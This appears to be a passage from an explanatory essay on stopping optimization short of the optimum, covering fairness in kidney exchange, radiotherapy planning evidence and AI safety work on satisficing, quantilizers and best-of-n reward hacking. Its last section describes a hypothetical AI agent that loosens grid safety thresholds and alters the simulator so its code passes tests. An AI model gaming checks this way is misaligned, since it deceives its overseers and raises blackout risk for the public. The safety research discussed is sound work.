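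One remedy is a lottery, but patients' chances depend on how it is run. Suppose pair H can swap with W or X, pair K can swap with X, Y or Z, and no other exchanges are possible. Every optimal plan then has four transplants and leaves out two of W, X, Y and Z. Choosing at random among the five such plans gives W and X a 60% chance each and Y and Z 40%, because W and X appear in more plans. Tossing one coin to choose W or X for H, and another to choose Y or Z for K, gives all four a 50% chance.

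*Fairness in Graph-Theoretical Optimization Problems* (2023) looks for lotteries of this kind, which maximize the chance of the patient least likely to be selected. *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange* (2026) develops randomized matching that still maximizes the number of transplants. Another method lists every optimal plan before choosing one, which is practical only when there are not too many.

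The UK breaks most ties with points instead. A patient earns 50 points for each earlier run they took part in, up to 50 for being hard to match, up to 15 for a good tissue match and 3 if the donors are close in age. Patients can understand why someone who has waited longer goes first, whereas a lottery treats someone who has waited two years the same as someone who joined last week. A programme could use points first and then a lottery for any remaining ties.

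Neither method helps a patient who appears in no optimal plan. In the UK scheme, 57% of the patients who were easiest to match received a transplant between 2021 and 2025, compared with 3 of the 96 who were incompatible with practically every donor. To help these 96, a programme may have to require a minimum number of highly sensitised patients in the plan, even if that means fewer transplants. *Fairness-aware kidney exchange and kidney paired donation* (2025) discusses this constraint alongside the lottery approach.

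A kidney exchange programme may lose few transplants by pursuing goals other than the total number. *Increasing Kidney-Exchange Options Within the Existing Living Donor Pool With CIAT* reports a simulation of CIAT, Dutch allocation software that gives priority to patients who are difficult to match. The software found matches for eight very hard-to-match patients, compared with one in reality, without reducing the total. Barkel and colleagues describe a study for the Dutch national programme that made quality-adjusted life-years (years of life weighted by health) the main objective instead of the number of transplants. It suggested that the programme would lose at most one transplant a year, while the patients it chose would gain significantly more healthy life.

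## Radiotherapy planning: when the last few percent are radiation dose

A kidney exchange programme can count its transplants, but radiotherapy software usually minimizes a score that has no direct medical meaning. Doctors recommend radiotherapy for more than half of all cancers. A machine sends radiation through the body from several angles, which damages healthy organs as well as the tumour. The planner must give the tumour its full dose, measured in gray (Gy), while sparing the organs around it.

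### How software builds a treatment plan

The software divides the beams into small beamlets and the body into small cubes called voxels. If x_j is the intensity of beamlet j, the dose in voxel i is

d_i = Σ_j D_ij x_j

where D_ij is the dose that one unit of beamlet j gives to voxel i. In the 20 head-and-neck cases that Gorissen (2021) used in *Interior point methods can exploit structure of convex piecewise linear functions*, the average patient had about 1,800 beamlets and 350,000 voxels.

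A common objective charges for every voxel whose dose falls outside a range from L_i to U_i:

penalty for voxel i = max(0, α_i (L_i − d_i), β_i (d_i − U_i))

The weight α_i is the penalty for each gray too little, and β_i is the penalty for each gray too much. The software minimizes the sum of the penalties. This is a linear program with no yes/no choices, so it is much easier to solve than unit commitment.

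Choosing the weights is harder. *Learning to Optimize Contextually Constrained Problems for Real-Time Decision-Generation* (2018) describes a planner who sets them, solves the problem, shows the result to the oncologist and starts again if the oncologist objects. Complex cases can take several days.

Suppose plan A gives 98% of the tumour its full dose with a 16% risk of damage to the rectum, plan B gives 97% with a 12% risk, and plan C gives 97% with a 14% risk. B is better than C, but choosing between A and B means trading tumour coverage against risk. If these are the only plans, A and B are both Pareto-optimal, meaning no other plan improves on either in one respect without being worse in another. The solver may return either, depending on the weights, and will report a gap of zero in both cases.

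Some clinics avoid setting weights by hand by using software that can calculate many Pareto-optimal plans for the planner to browse, or optimize the goals in order of priority, as kidney exchange programmes do. Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center's ECHO system takes the second approach. It enforces the critical dose limits, then optimizes tumour coverage and organ sparing in turn, which typically takes one to two hours, according to *Deep Learning 3D Dose Prediction for Conventional Lung IMRT* (2021).

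### Why a gap in the score is not a clinical quantity

Doctors judge a plan largely by dose-volume limits, which cap the share of an organ that may receive more than a given dose. *A rule‐based, feedback‐driven framework for fully automated prostate VMAT planning* (Sangster, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) describes a New Zealand clinic where no more than 3% of the rectum may receive 60 Gy and no more than 50% may receive 40 Gy.

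A plan with a better score can break a dose-volume limit. For example, an organ might be divided into ten equal parts, with one penalty point for each gray above 35 in each part and a limit that at most 30% of the organ may receive 40 Gy or more. A plan that gives every part 41 Gy scores 60 points but breaks the limit, because the whole organ receives more than 40 Gy. A plan that gives three parts 60 Gy and the rest 30 Gy meets the limit but scores 75 points, which is 25% worse.

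Gorissen, den Hertog and Hoffmann (2014), in *Mixed integer programming improves comprehensibility and plan quality in inverse optimization*, found much larger mismatches in prostate brachytherapy, in which a radioactive source travels through thin tubes inserted into the prostate. For one patient, an experienced planner preferred a plan whose penalty was 4.6 times the optimum. For another, two plans had similar dose-volume figures even though their penalties differed by a factor of 12. The study had only three patients, and the planner was one of its authors.

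Choosing where to put the tubes makes the problem a MIP. Gorissen and colleagues calculated that stopping the solver at a MIP gap of 50%, when the incumbent is at most twice the best bound, would make solving four times faster and raise the penalty by only 5%. They expected no loss of clinical quality on average.

Software can optimize dose-volume limits directly, with a yes/no variable for whether each voxel meets its limit. *A Convex Optimization Approach to Radiation Treatment Planning with Dose Constraints* (2018) says the resulting MIP takes too much computation for most clinical cases. Brachytherapy models are smaller, and Gorissen and colleagues built one that maximizes the share of the prostate that receives the full dose. If a plan's gap is one percentage point, a better plan could cover at most another 1% of the prostate. Proving optimality took more than 24 hours, so they stopped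 at 95% coverage or after 15 minutes. The model didn't penalize dose outside the prostate, and for one patient the planner disliked most of the plans because too much dose fell there.

*Biological optimization for mediastinal lymphoma radiotherapy* minimizes the estimated risks of recurrence and of death from radiation damage. For the patients whose hearts and lungs would otherwise receive the most radiation, the software left the part of the target nearest the heart untreated. That plan is right only if the risk estimates are accurate, and the model did not account for radiation to the breasts.

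An optimality gap has a physical meaning when the objective is itself a dose. In the 20 cases above, Gorissen minimized a weighted average of doses to the tumour and organs. He compared an exact method with L-BFGS, a fast method that many commercial planning systems use. L-BFGS ended 4.4 Gy above the optimum on average (range 1.6 to 8.9 Gy), even after about ten times as many steps as clinics usually allow. His own program found near-exact answers in under a minute on average. Commercial versions of L-BFGS may be better tuned than the one he tested, but a gap of several grays is worth closing when that takes a minute of computing.

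### Better plans than the ones patients received

Moore, Schmidt and colleagues (2015), in *Quantifying Unnecessary Normal Tissue Complication Risks due to Suboptimal Planning*, estimated how much avoidable complication risk human planners leave in their treatment plans. They studied 219 men who had received 79.2 Gy for prostate cancer in RTOG 0126, an American trial. They used the 22 plans that spared the rectum best to build a model that predicts the rectal dose a good planner could achieve for a given patient's anatomy.

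They then converted doses into the risk of moderate or worse rectal complications with a standard formula:

D_eff = (Σ v_k D_k^(1/n))^n

risk = Φ((D_eff − TD50) / (m × TD50))

Here v_k is the share of the rectum that receives dose D_k, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and TD50 is the dose that would harm half of patients. The recommended values are 76.9 Gy for TD50, 0.13 for m and 0.09 for n. Because n is small, the hottest parts of the rectum determine most of the risk. At an effective dose of 66.9 Gy, the risk is 16%, and reducing that dose by 3 Gy lowers the risk to 10%.

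By this estimate, the men's plans averaged 4.7 percentage points of avoidable risk, or about one extra complication for every 21 men. The avoidable risk was at least 5 points for 43% of the men and at least 10 for 9%. Moore and colleagues checked the estimate by making new plans for 30 of the men. The new plans kept the tumour coverage and lowered the average estimated risk in every group tested, but they made the dose within the target less even.

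The evidence from the men's actual complications is weaker. Among men with a similar, low unavoidable risk, 10 of the 73 with worse plans had complications, compared with 6 of the 73 with better ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Three of the researchers also had research or licensing agreements with Varian, which sells planning software.

Planners seem to have stopped once a plan was acceptable. Many of the worse plans met all of the trial's limits for the rectum, and planners left less avoidable risk in men whose anatomy made the limits hard to meet. This avoidable risk is not a solver's optimality gap, because a solver can't correct it if the planner never asks for less rectal dose.

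### Bad plans and slightly worse ones

Some plans are much worse than these. In an international trial for advanced head and neck cancer, reviewers found that 12% of patients had plans with faults likely to seriously reduce tumour control. Among patients who received at least 60 Gy, two-year survival was 50% for the 87 with such plans and 70% for the 502 whose plans had followed the protocol from the start. *Towards human-centric intelligent treatment planning for radiation therapy* cites this difference as evidence that poor planning harms patients.

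Such faults affected 30% of patients at centres that enrolled fewer than five, but only 5% at centres that enrolled 20 or more. Small centres may also have given worse care in other ways, so planning may not explain the whole difference in survival. These plans also failed to treat the tumour properly, so their results can't show what the last percent of a sound plan is worth. *Protocol compliance in a multicentric phase III trial* (de Leeuw, Giralt and colleagues, 2024), which covered a later trial with 221 patients, found no significant link between departures from the experimental treatment's protocol and control of the cancer.

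### Automated planning against human planners

Several hospitals now let software adjust the objectives that planners used to tune by hand. Stanford has used such a program for head and neck cancer since 2020. *Clinical implementation of an automated VMAT treatment planning script* (Kovalchuk, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared 500 manual plans from before the change with 500 automated plans from after it. Tumour coverage met the prescription in both groups. The average dose to the parotid (salivary) gland on the more exposed side fell from 34 to 30 Gy, and the maximum dose to the brainstem fell from 29.8 to 26.2 Gy. The patients were not randomized, and the hospital's methods may have improved in other ways. However, a test on 10 patients planned both ways gave similar reductions.

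Sangster and colleagues planned treatment for 50 prostate patients with and without automation. Automation reduced the share of the rectum that received at least 24 Gy by 8 percentage points, but made no significant difference at 48 Gy and above. In the formula used for RTOG 0126, high doses account for almost all of the risk, so these patients' estimated risk of rectal complications would barely change.

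Other results from 2025 and 2026 are mixed. *From data to treatment plan* (2026) found no significant differences in dose between automated and manual plans for 60 breast cancer patients. *Automated stereotactic radiosurgery planning using a human-in-the-loop reasoning large language model agent* (Nusrat, Francisco and colleagues, 2025) reports that a language model's plans matched those of human planners on the main measures and gave a lower dose to the cochlea, part of the inner ear.

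Doctors often prefer automated plans. In *Auto-Segmentation and Auto-Planning in Automated Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer* (2025), three reviewers compared plans for 20 patients and rated the automated one better in 45 of 60 reviews. But in *Evaluation of deep learning‐based automated radiotherapy planning for early‐stage lung cancer* (2025), one oncologist preferred the automated plan in 10 of 16 cases and another in only 6, although both considered all of them acceptable. Experts who disagree this often are unlikely to notice an improvement of a percent or two in any score.

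Tests on past patients may also make the software look better than it is. Kovalchuk and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors chose 83% of the automated plans in a simulation but only 61% when the plans were for patients awaiting treatment. *A retrospective study of automatic progressive optimization for lung cancer radiotherapy plans* (2025) warns that its automated plans may look better partly because the manual ones came from different software and machines. None of these comparisons measured whether patients had fewer complications.

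A randomized trial called DARS changed what planners aimed for and measured the effect on patients. Half of its 112 participants with throat cancer had plans that also limited the dose to the swallowing muscles, according to the Institute of Cancer Research's *Trial results support ‘new gold standard’ for head and neck cancer radiotherapy*. The limit was an average of 50 Gy to the muscles outside the high-dose target, and patients with these plans reported clearly better swallowing after 12 months, according to *Predictors of time to feeding-tube independence* (2026). Solving the old objective perfectly would not have produced this benefit, because that objective didn't include those muscles.

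### From the ideal dose to the patient

The software at the New Zealand clinic first finds the ideal beam intensities while ignoring the machine's limits, then converts them into movements the machine can perform. Tumour coverage falls in the second step, so the automated program loosens the organ dose limit that restricts coverage most and tries again, up to ten times. Sangster and colleagues don't report how much this reduces organ sparing. As when airlines plan aircraft and crews separately, a gap of zero in the first step is weak evidence of the final plan's quality.

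Planning time can also matter more than a small gap. The automated New Zealand plans took 39 minutes on average, against an informal estimate of two hours by hand. *Towards human-centric intelligent treatment planning for radiation therapy* cites a finding that each day of delay raises the risk of death by 2% for patients with high-grade gliomas (fast-growing brain tumours). If treatment has to wait for the plan, spending an extra day refining it could easily do more harm than good.

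Uncertainty about how tissue responds matters less for comparing plans than for predicting harm. When Moore and colleagues fitted the risk formula to the trial's patients, they got a TD50 of 75.5 Gy and an m of 0.10, which matched the data about as well as the recommended values. At an effective dose of 66.9 Gy, the risk is 13% with the fitted values and 16% with the recommended ones. But cutting the dose by 3 Gy lowers the risk by about 6 points with either set, so the choice between two plans needn't change, as with a uniform error in prices.

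The formula also gives a rough estimate of the harm from a small gap. Gorissen stopped his program within 0.1 Gy of the optimum when he compared treatment plans. If that whole 0.1 Gy fell on the rectum's effective dose, the risk would rise from 16% by about 0.2 percentage points, or one extra complication for every 400 men. Avoiding this would be worthwhile across a country and takes only seconds of computing, but no clinic could detect the difference in its own patients.

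Changes in the patient's body are much larger. People lose weight and tumours shrink during weeks of treatment, so the delivered dose differs from the plan. Heukelom, Kantor and colleagues (2020), in *Differences between planned and delivered dose for head and neck cancer*, recalculated the dose for 52 patients from scans taken on treatment days. The median difference was small for most organs, but the mean dose to individual parotid glands differed from the plan by up to 7 Gy, and the estimated risk of at least one complication changed by more than 5 percentage points in nine patients.

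Doctors replanned 13 of the 52 patients during treatment, but only five of those were among the nine. If they had recalculated the risk after the tenth session and replanned wherever it had changed by more than 5 points, they would have caught six of the nine and made only one unnecessary plan.

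## What mild optimization would give up

Hospitals, airlines and grid operators stop their solvers early to save time, and would take a better plan if they could get it sooner. Researchers who study mild optimization would stop early even if a full search took no time or computing power, because they expect a powerful system to find plans that score well for the wrong reasons.

Marklund and colleagues describe such a plan on the power grid. A utility asks a very capable AI agent to maintain the code that manages its grid, and scores the agent on the number of outages and whether the code passes regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds and alters the simulator so the code still passes. The score improves, but a catastrophic blackout becomes more likely. The utility could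 forbid this trick once someone noticed it, but Marklund and colleagues argue there are too many others to rule out in advance. An agent acting at random would probably do little damage, since it would rarely get a change accepted.

### Satisficing, limited search and quantilizers

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the grid has 100 outages a year, that good engineering could cut them to 80, and that loosening the thresholds would cut them to 10.

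Satisficing means accepting any plan that reaches a threshold, such as 85 outages or fewer. Both plans qualify, so the result depends on which one the system finds first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested satisficing for AI systems but acknowledged this flaw. Taylor et al. (2016), who survey open problems in making AI safe, illustrate it with a system told to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with a 99.9% chance of success. The first plan it considers might be to make as many paperclips as physically possible, which would meet that threshold.

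According to Arbital, giving a system a task with a natural end, such as painting one car, doesn't make it mild, because it can always work to raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%. Arbital also notes that a satisficer has no reason to remain one, and may build a maximizer if doing so would meet its threshold.

Limits on search effort restrict how much computing or time a system may use, or how many options it may consider. Designers of chess programs for human opponents often limit how many moves ahead the program looks. In machine learning, early stopping ends training before the model fits the quirks of its data. Taylor et al. observed in 2016 that many AI systems were mild optimizers only because they lacked resources, and warned that this limit would become less dependable as systems improved.

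Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer. It starts from a base distribution, which gives each option a a probability D(a), for example the probability that a person would choose it. Each option also has a score U(a). The quantilizer ranks the options by score, takes the best ones until their probabilities add up to q, and draws one of them at random. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the rule exactly:

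Q(a) = D(a)/q if option a is in the top fraction q, and 0 if it is not

An option that straddles the boundary gets whatever probability remains. With q = 1, the system imitates the base distribution. As q shrinks towards zero, it picks the best-scoring option in that distribution.

No option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was. Write h(a) for any harm that the score leaves out, where h(a) is never negative. Then

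expected harm = Σ Q(a) h(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) h(a)

A quantilizer that draws from the top 10% therefore does at most 10 times as much harm on average as sampling from the base distribution would, and one that draws from the top 1% does at most 100 times as much.

On the invented grid, suppose engineers loosen the thresholds in one plan out of 10,000. Those plans have the best scores, so a quantilizer with q = 1% picks one of them 1% of the time. With q = 0.01%, it would always pick one. The protection depends on harmful plans being rare in the base distribution and on q being well above their share.

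The bound also covers only one decision at a time, and MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose a blackout requires the same unusual choice on five days in a row, and engineers make that choice independently on 1% of days. The chance that they make it on any given five days in a row is one in 10 billion. A quantilizer with q = 10% may make the choice on up to 10% of days, which could raise the chance to one in 100,000. The blackout could then be 100,000 times as likely, although each day's choice is at most 10 times as likely.

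### A 1% gap tolerance is not a mild setting

Mild optimization could give up more than the 0.1% to a few percent that companies commonly accept as a gap, because a gap measures how good a plan is, not how hard the software searched for it. On the invented grid, where the optimum is 10 outages, a solver that minimized outages with a tolerance of 1% would not stop at 80. It would still have to find a plan with 10, and would loosen the thresholds to get there.

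A delivery tour shows how large the difference can be. The tour has 100 stops at random points in a square with sides of length 1, and distances are straight lines.

| How the tour is chosen | Typical length | Multiple of the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Any order, at random | 52 | 6.7 |
| At random from the best 10% of orders | 48 | 6.2 |
| At random from the best 1% of orders | 46 | 5.9 |
| The best of a million random orders | 40 to 42 | 5.1 to 5.4 |
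| A solver that stops at a 1% gap | at most 7.9 | 1.01 |
| The optimum | 7.8 | 1 |

The average distance between two random points in the square is 0.521, so a random tour with 100 legs averages 52.1. The length of a single leg has a standard deviation of 0.248, which would give the whole tour a standard deviation of about 2.5 if the legs were independent. The actual figure is about 2.2, because every tour has to visit every stop, so a remote stop lengthens all of them. The best of a million draws from a normal distribution typically lies 4.9 standard deviations below the average, which puts the best of a million random tours between 41 and 42.

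As the number of stops grows, the average length of the shortest route approaches 0.7124 times the square root of that number, which gives 7.1 for 100 stops. The actual average for 100 stops is about 7.8, because stops near the edge of the square have fewer neighbours.

The best of a million random tours closes only about a quarter of the gap in length between a random tour and the best one, because it is only a one-in-a-million tour among about 5 × 10^155 possible ones. An ordinary local search usually gets within several percent of the optimum in less computing time than it takes to draw and measure those million tours. Limiting computing time is therefore not the same as limiting optimization, because a good algorithm can do a great deal of optimizing in a second.

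It would be unfair to judge the proposal by a quantilizer that uses random tours as its base distribution, since nobody would choose delivery routes at random. If a company replaced its solver with one, its drivers would travel about six times as far.

### Starting from experienced planners' plans

MIRI suggests that the base distribution could reflect how likely a human is to take each action. A company could use the plans its experienced planners would make, so its loss would start from the gap between good practice and the best plans. The few comparisons in earlier sections suggest how large that gap is.

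| Plans made by | Compared with | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| One Amazon driver | a similar route that keeps the zones together | 1.4% of travel time |
| UPS drivers | ORION's routes | 4% to 5% of the cost of drivers' time |
| A European low-cost airline | optimized crew pairings | 4% to 10% of the number of pairings |
| American airlines in the early 1990s | the cost of flying time alone | 10% to 15% of the cost of flying time |

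None of these figures cleanly measures the gap, because ORION's routes may not be optimal, the low-cost airline's planners may have had preferences that the model ignored, and the American airlines already used software.

Suppose the plans that planners write cost 5% more than the optimum on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, and also do hidden harm worth 0.1% of cost. The table shows what a quantilizer would do with that base distribution if costs are normally distributed.

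| q | Average cost above the optimum | Most hidden harm on average | Worst-case total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (imitation) | 5.0% | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 50% | 3.8% | 0.2% | 4.0% |
| 10% | 2.4% | 1.0% | 3.4% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 10% | 11% |

A quantilizer with q = 10% would recover about half of what the planners lose, and would still leave a plan 2.4% above the optimum. With q = 1% the visible loss is small, but the limit on hidden harm is too high to be reassuring. The best guarantee comes from a value of q between 10% and 20%, and that value would change if the planners' plans varied more or did less harm.

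A loss of 2.4% is far more than a typical gap tolerance allows. On MISO's estimated production costs of $14.5 billion a year, it would come to about $340 million, compared with at most $14.5 million under MISO's 0.1% tolerance. A 2.4% loss is also at least five times the percentage that CAISO is estimated to have saved by tightening its tolerance.

A grid operator could avoid most of that loss by using its own past schedules as the base distribution, since almost all of them are within 0.1% of the optimum. But they are that good because a solver had already searched very hard for them, and the quantilizer would be safe only if the operator was right to trust them.

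### Which limits resemble a gap tolerance

| Limit | Closest industrial practice | What it gives up | Protection against a flawed objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap tolerance | the same | at most the tolerance | almost none |
| Satisficing threshold | a target cost at which the solver stops | anything from nothing to a great deal, depending on the threshold | depends on which plan the system finds first |
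| Time or computing limit | a solver's time limit | little with a good algorithm, a lot with a poor one | little, unless the search is weak |
| Penalty for leaving a trusted plan | plan stability, ORION's soft bounds | depends on the size of the penalty | discourages unusual plans |
| Quantilizer | none in common use | a few percent with planners' plans, far more with random ones | average harm at most 1/q times the base distribution's |

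The penalty is the closest thing in industry to what AI safety researchers want, because it keeps the system near plans that people already know. In the Munich timetables, limiting changes made the best score for lecturers 1% to 26% worse, depending on how tight the limit was.

But a penalty doesn't provide the quantilizer's guarantee. ORION weighs each route's cost against its distance from the base route and picks the one with the best total. If that route has a hidden fault, the driver gets the fault every time, even if drivers had chosen the route only once in a million days. Carey shows that rules that settle on one action by weighing optimization against imitation can lose an unlimited amount. A quantilizer chooses at random among many plans, so no single hidden fault can dominate. In a real operation, though, this randomness would make plans change from day to day, as they did in the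 first version of ORION.

Satisficers and quantilizers also differ in whether they would hand the job to a stronger optimizer. MIRI argues that a quantilizer would avoid delegating to a maximizer if doing so were bizarre under the base distribution. In scheduling, it wouldn't be, because experienced planners run commercial solvers every day. A base distribution built from everything they do would include running a solver to a gap of 0.01%. The company would have to define the base distribution over finished plans or leave those solver runs out.

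### Measurements of milder systems

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the score differed from what the designer wanted. In one, a car between two hills earned points for being further to the right, while the designer wanted it to reach a finish line quickly. In another, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, while the designer wanted it to stay up and move ahead. In the third, a pinball game, a player could run up the score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer disapproved of.

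Software that fully optimized the score gamed it in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, and the robot leaned forward until it fell. The quantilizers learned from the best-scoring half, quarter, tenth or hundredth of a set of human demonstrations, and they beat the full optimizers every time.

The quantilizers did less well against software that imitated all the demonstrations. On the hopping robot, the version that used the top 1% was much better than imitation, but on the other two tasks the quantilizers were somewhat worse. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperformed the baselines is therefore too strong. A shortage of data may be one reason for the weaker results. There were 3,835 demonstrations for the robot but only 380 for pinball, so the top 1% for pinball was about four games. Carey also didn't train any software directly on what the designer wanted,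 so the experiment can't show how much a quantilizer gives up compared with optimizing the right objective.

More recent measurements come from language models. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n answers, a second model rates them, and the user gets the highest-rated one. *Explained simply quantilizers* describes this as a simpler method that is almost as good as quantilizing. It has a similar guarantee, because an answer can be selected only if the model writes it, so its chance of selection is at most n times its probability in a single sample. With n = 100, the limit on harm is the same as for a quantilizer with q = 1%.

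Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, proved under fairly general conditions that if the ratings are imperfect, the true quality of the chosen answers either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction once. In the case that worries safety researchers, quality rises and then falls, because a larger n makes it more likely that the winner is an answer the second model has overrated.

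In one experiment, the researchers took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the ratings exactly right for 95% of them. In the top 5%, they reversed the relationship, so that the highest-rated answers were the worst. They then compared best-of-n with a softer version, which draws one of the n answers at random but favours those with higher ratings. From about n = 50, the softer version, tuned to the right strength, produced answers of about 10% higher true quality than best-of-n. However, the researchers had deliberately put the fault among the highest-rated answers, which are the ones a maximizer picks.

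In a more realistic test, they trained the rating models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons between answers, with a quarter of the comparisons mislabelled in some runs. Where quality rose and then fell, stopping at the right n or softening the selection kept it at its peak. The model that wrote the answers had 1.4 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes the same rise and fall as common, and proposes making the ratings more pessimistic instead of drawing fewer answers.

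If the ratings had been right everywhere, softer selection could only have made the answers worse. Whether milder optimization costs or saves money therefore depends on how accurate the objective is for the options that score best. A grid's production costs are fairly accurate for those options because the power plants have quoted their prices, so an operator should expect to lose money by optimizing less. None of these experiments used a planning problem with a known optimum, so the estimate of a few percent for planners' plans remains untested.

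### Who thinks the cost is acceptable

Khalaf and colleagues can tune the strength of selection because they know the true quality of some answers, for instance from a better but more expensive rating model. A delivery company can do the same by comparing what plans from a light search and a heavy one would have cost on past days. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, doubt that this works for general-purpose AI. They argue that nobody can tell in advance when more optimization will start to do harm, so developers need a principled limit on it. Without one, they expect systems to eventually escape human control. On that view, some loss of performance is clearly worth accepting.

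The two positions are compatible if they apply to different kinds of harm. A company can measure late deliveries after a bad week and adjust, but a utility can't learn how much optimization is too much by observing repeated catastrophic blackouts.

Marklund and colleagues think that a limit can be worthwhile but regard its cost as serious. They study a system that chooses a distribution P over its options to maximize

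λ × (expected score under P) − (distance of P from a starting distribution)

where λ sets the optimization pressure and the distance is a standard statistical measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They prove that however little the designer has managed to communicate about what matters, some scoring rule and some λ above zero give a better result than the starting distribution. The result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, doesn't establish how much better, and it gives no way to find λ. They call for methods that reduce the risk without limiting capability, such as systems that keep learning people's preferences while they work.

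*Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) is more tolerant of stopping short of the optimum in ordinary software services. Contracts usually set a minimum level of performance rather than the best the supplier could achieve, and a customer who gets that minimum has no grounds for complaint. The paper recommends satisficing, alone or combined with optimization, as a basis for deciding when a software agent has failed. The threshold may have to change as people learn what the agent can do. This is a reasonable rule for assigning blame, but it doesn't reduce the forgone savings.

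Others doubt that quantilizers are the right form of mild optimization. In a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, one participant calls the idea "cool" but sees training one as an open problem. Arbital points out that if good long-run outcomes are very unlikely to begin with, a quantilizer would tend to fail to reach them. The inequality that limits harm also limits benefit. If a plan to cure a disease has a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing in the base distribution, a quantilizer with q = 1% has at most a one-in-10-million chance of choosing it, however good the plan is.

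*When to use quantilization* sets out the conditions under which the method could be worth what it gives up, and concludes that "the jury is still out". Doing somewhat better than a human must be enough for the task. Everything important must be reflected either in the score or in the human behavior the system imitates. The system must not make rare, very large benefits less likely. And some fairly common plans must score much better than the average one, since otherwise imitating people works just as well and is safer.

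Delivery routing meets most of these conditions. A route a few percent shorter than the usual one is useful, experienced drivers already avoid most bad routes, and there is no rare, enormous benefit to miss. Drivers' routes also vary enough for the better ones to be worth copying. A search for new medicines fails the first condition if no human plan has come close to working. In that case, a mild optimizer that stayed near human practice could give up nearly all of the value.
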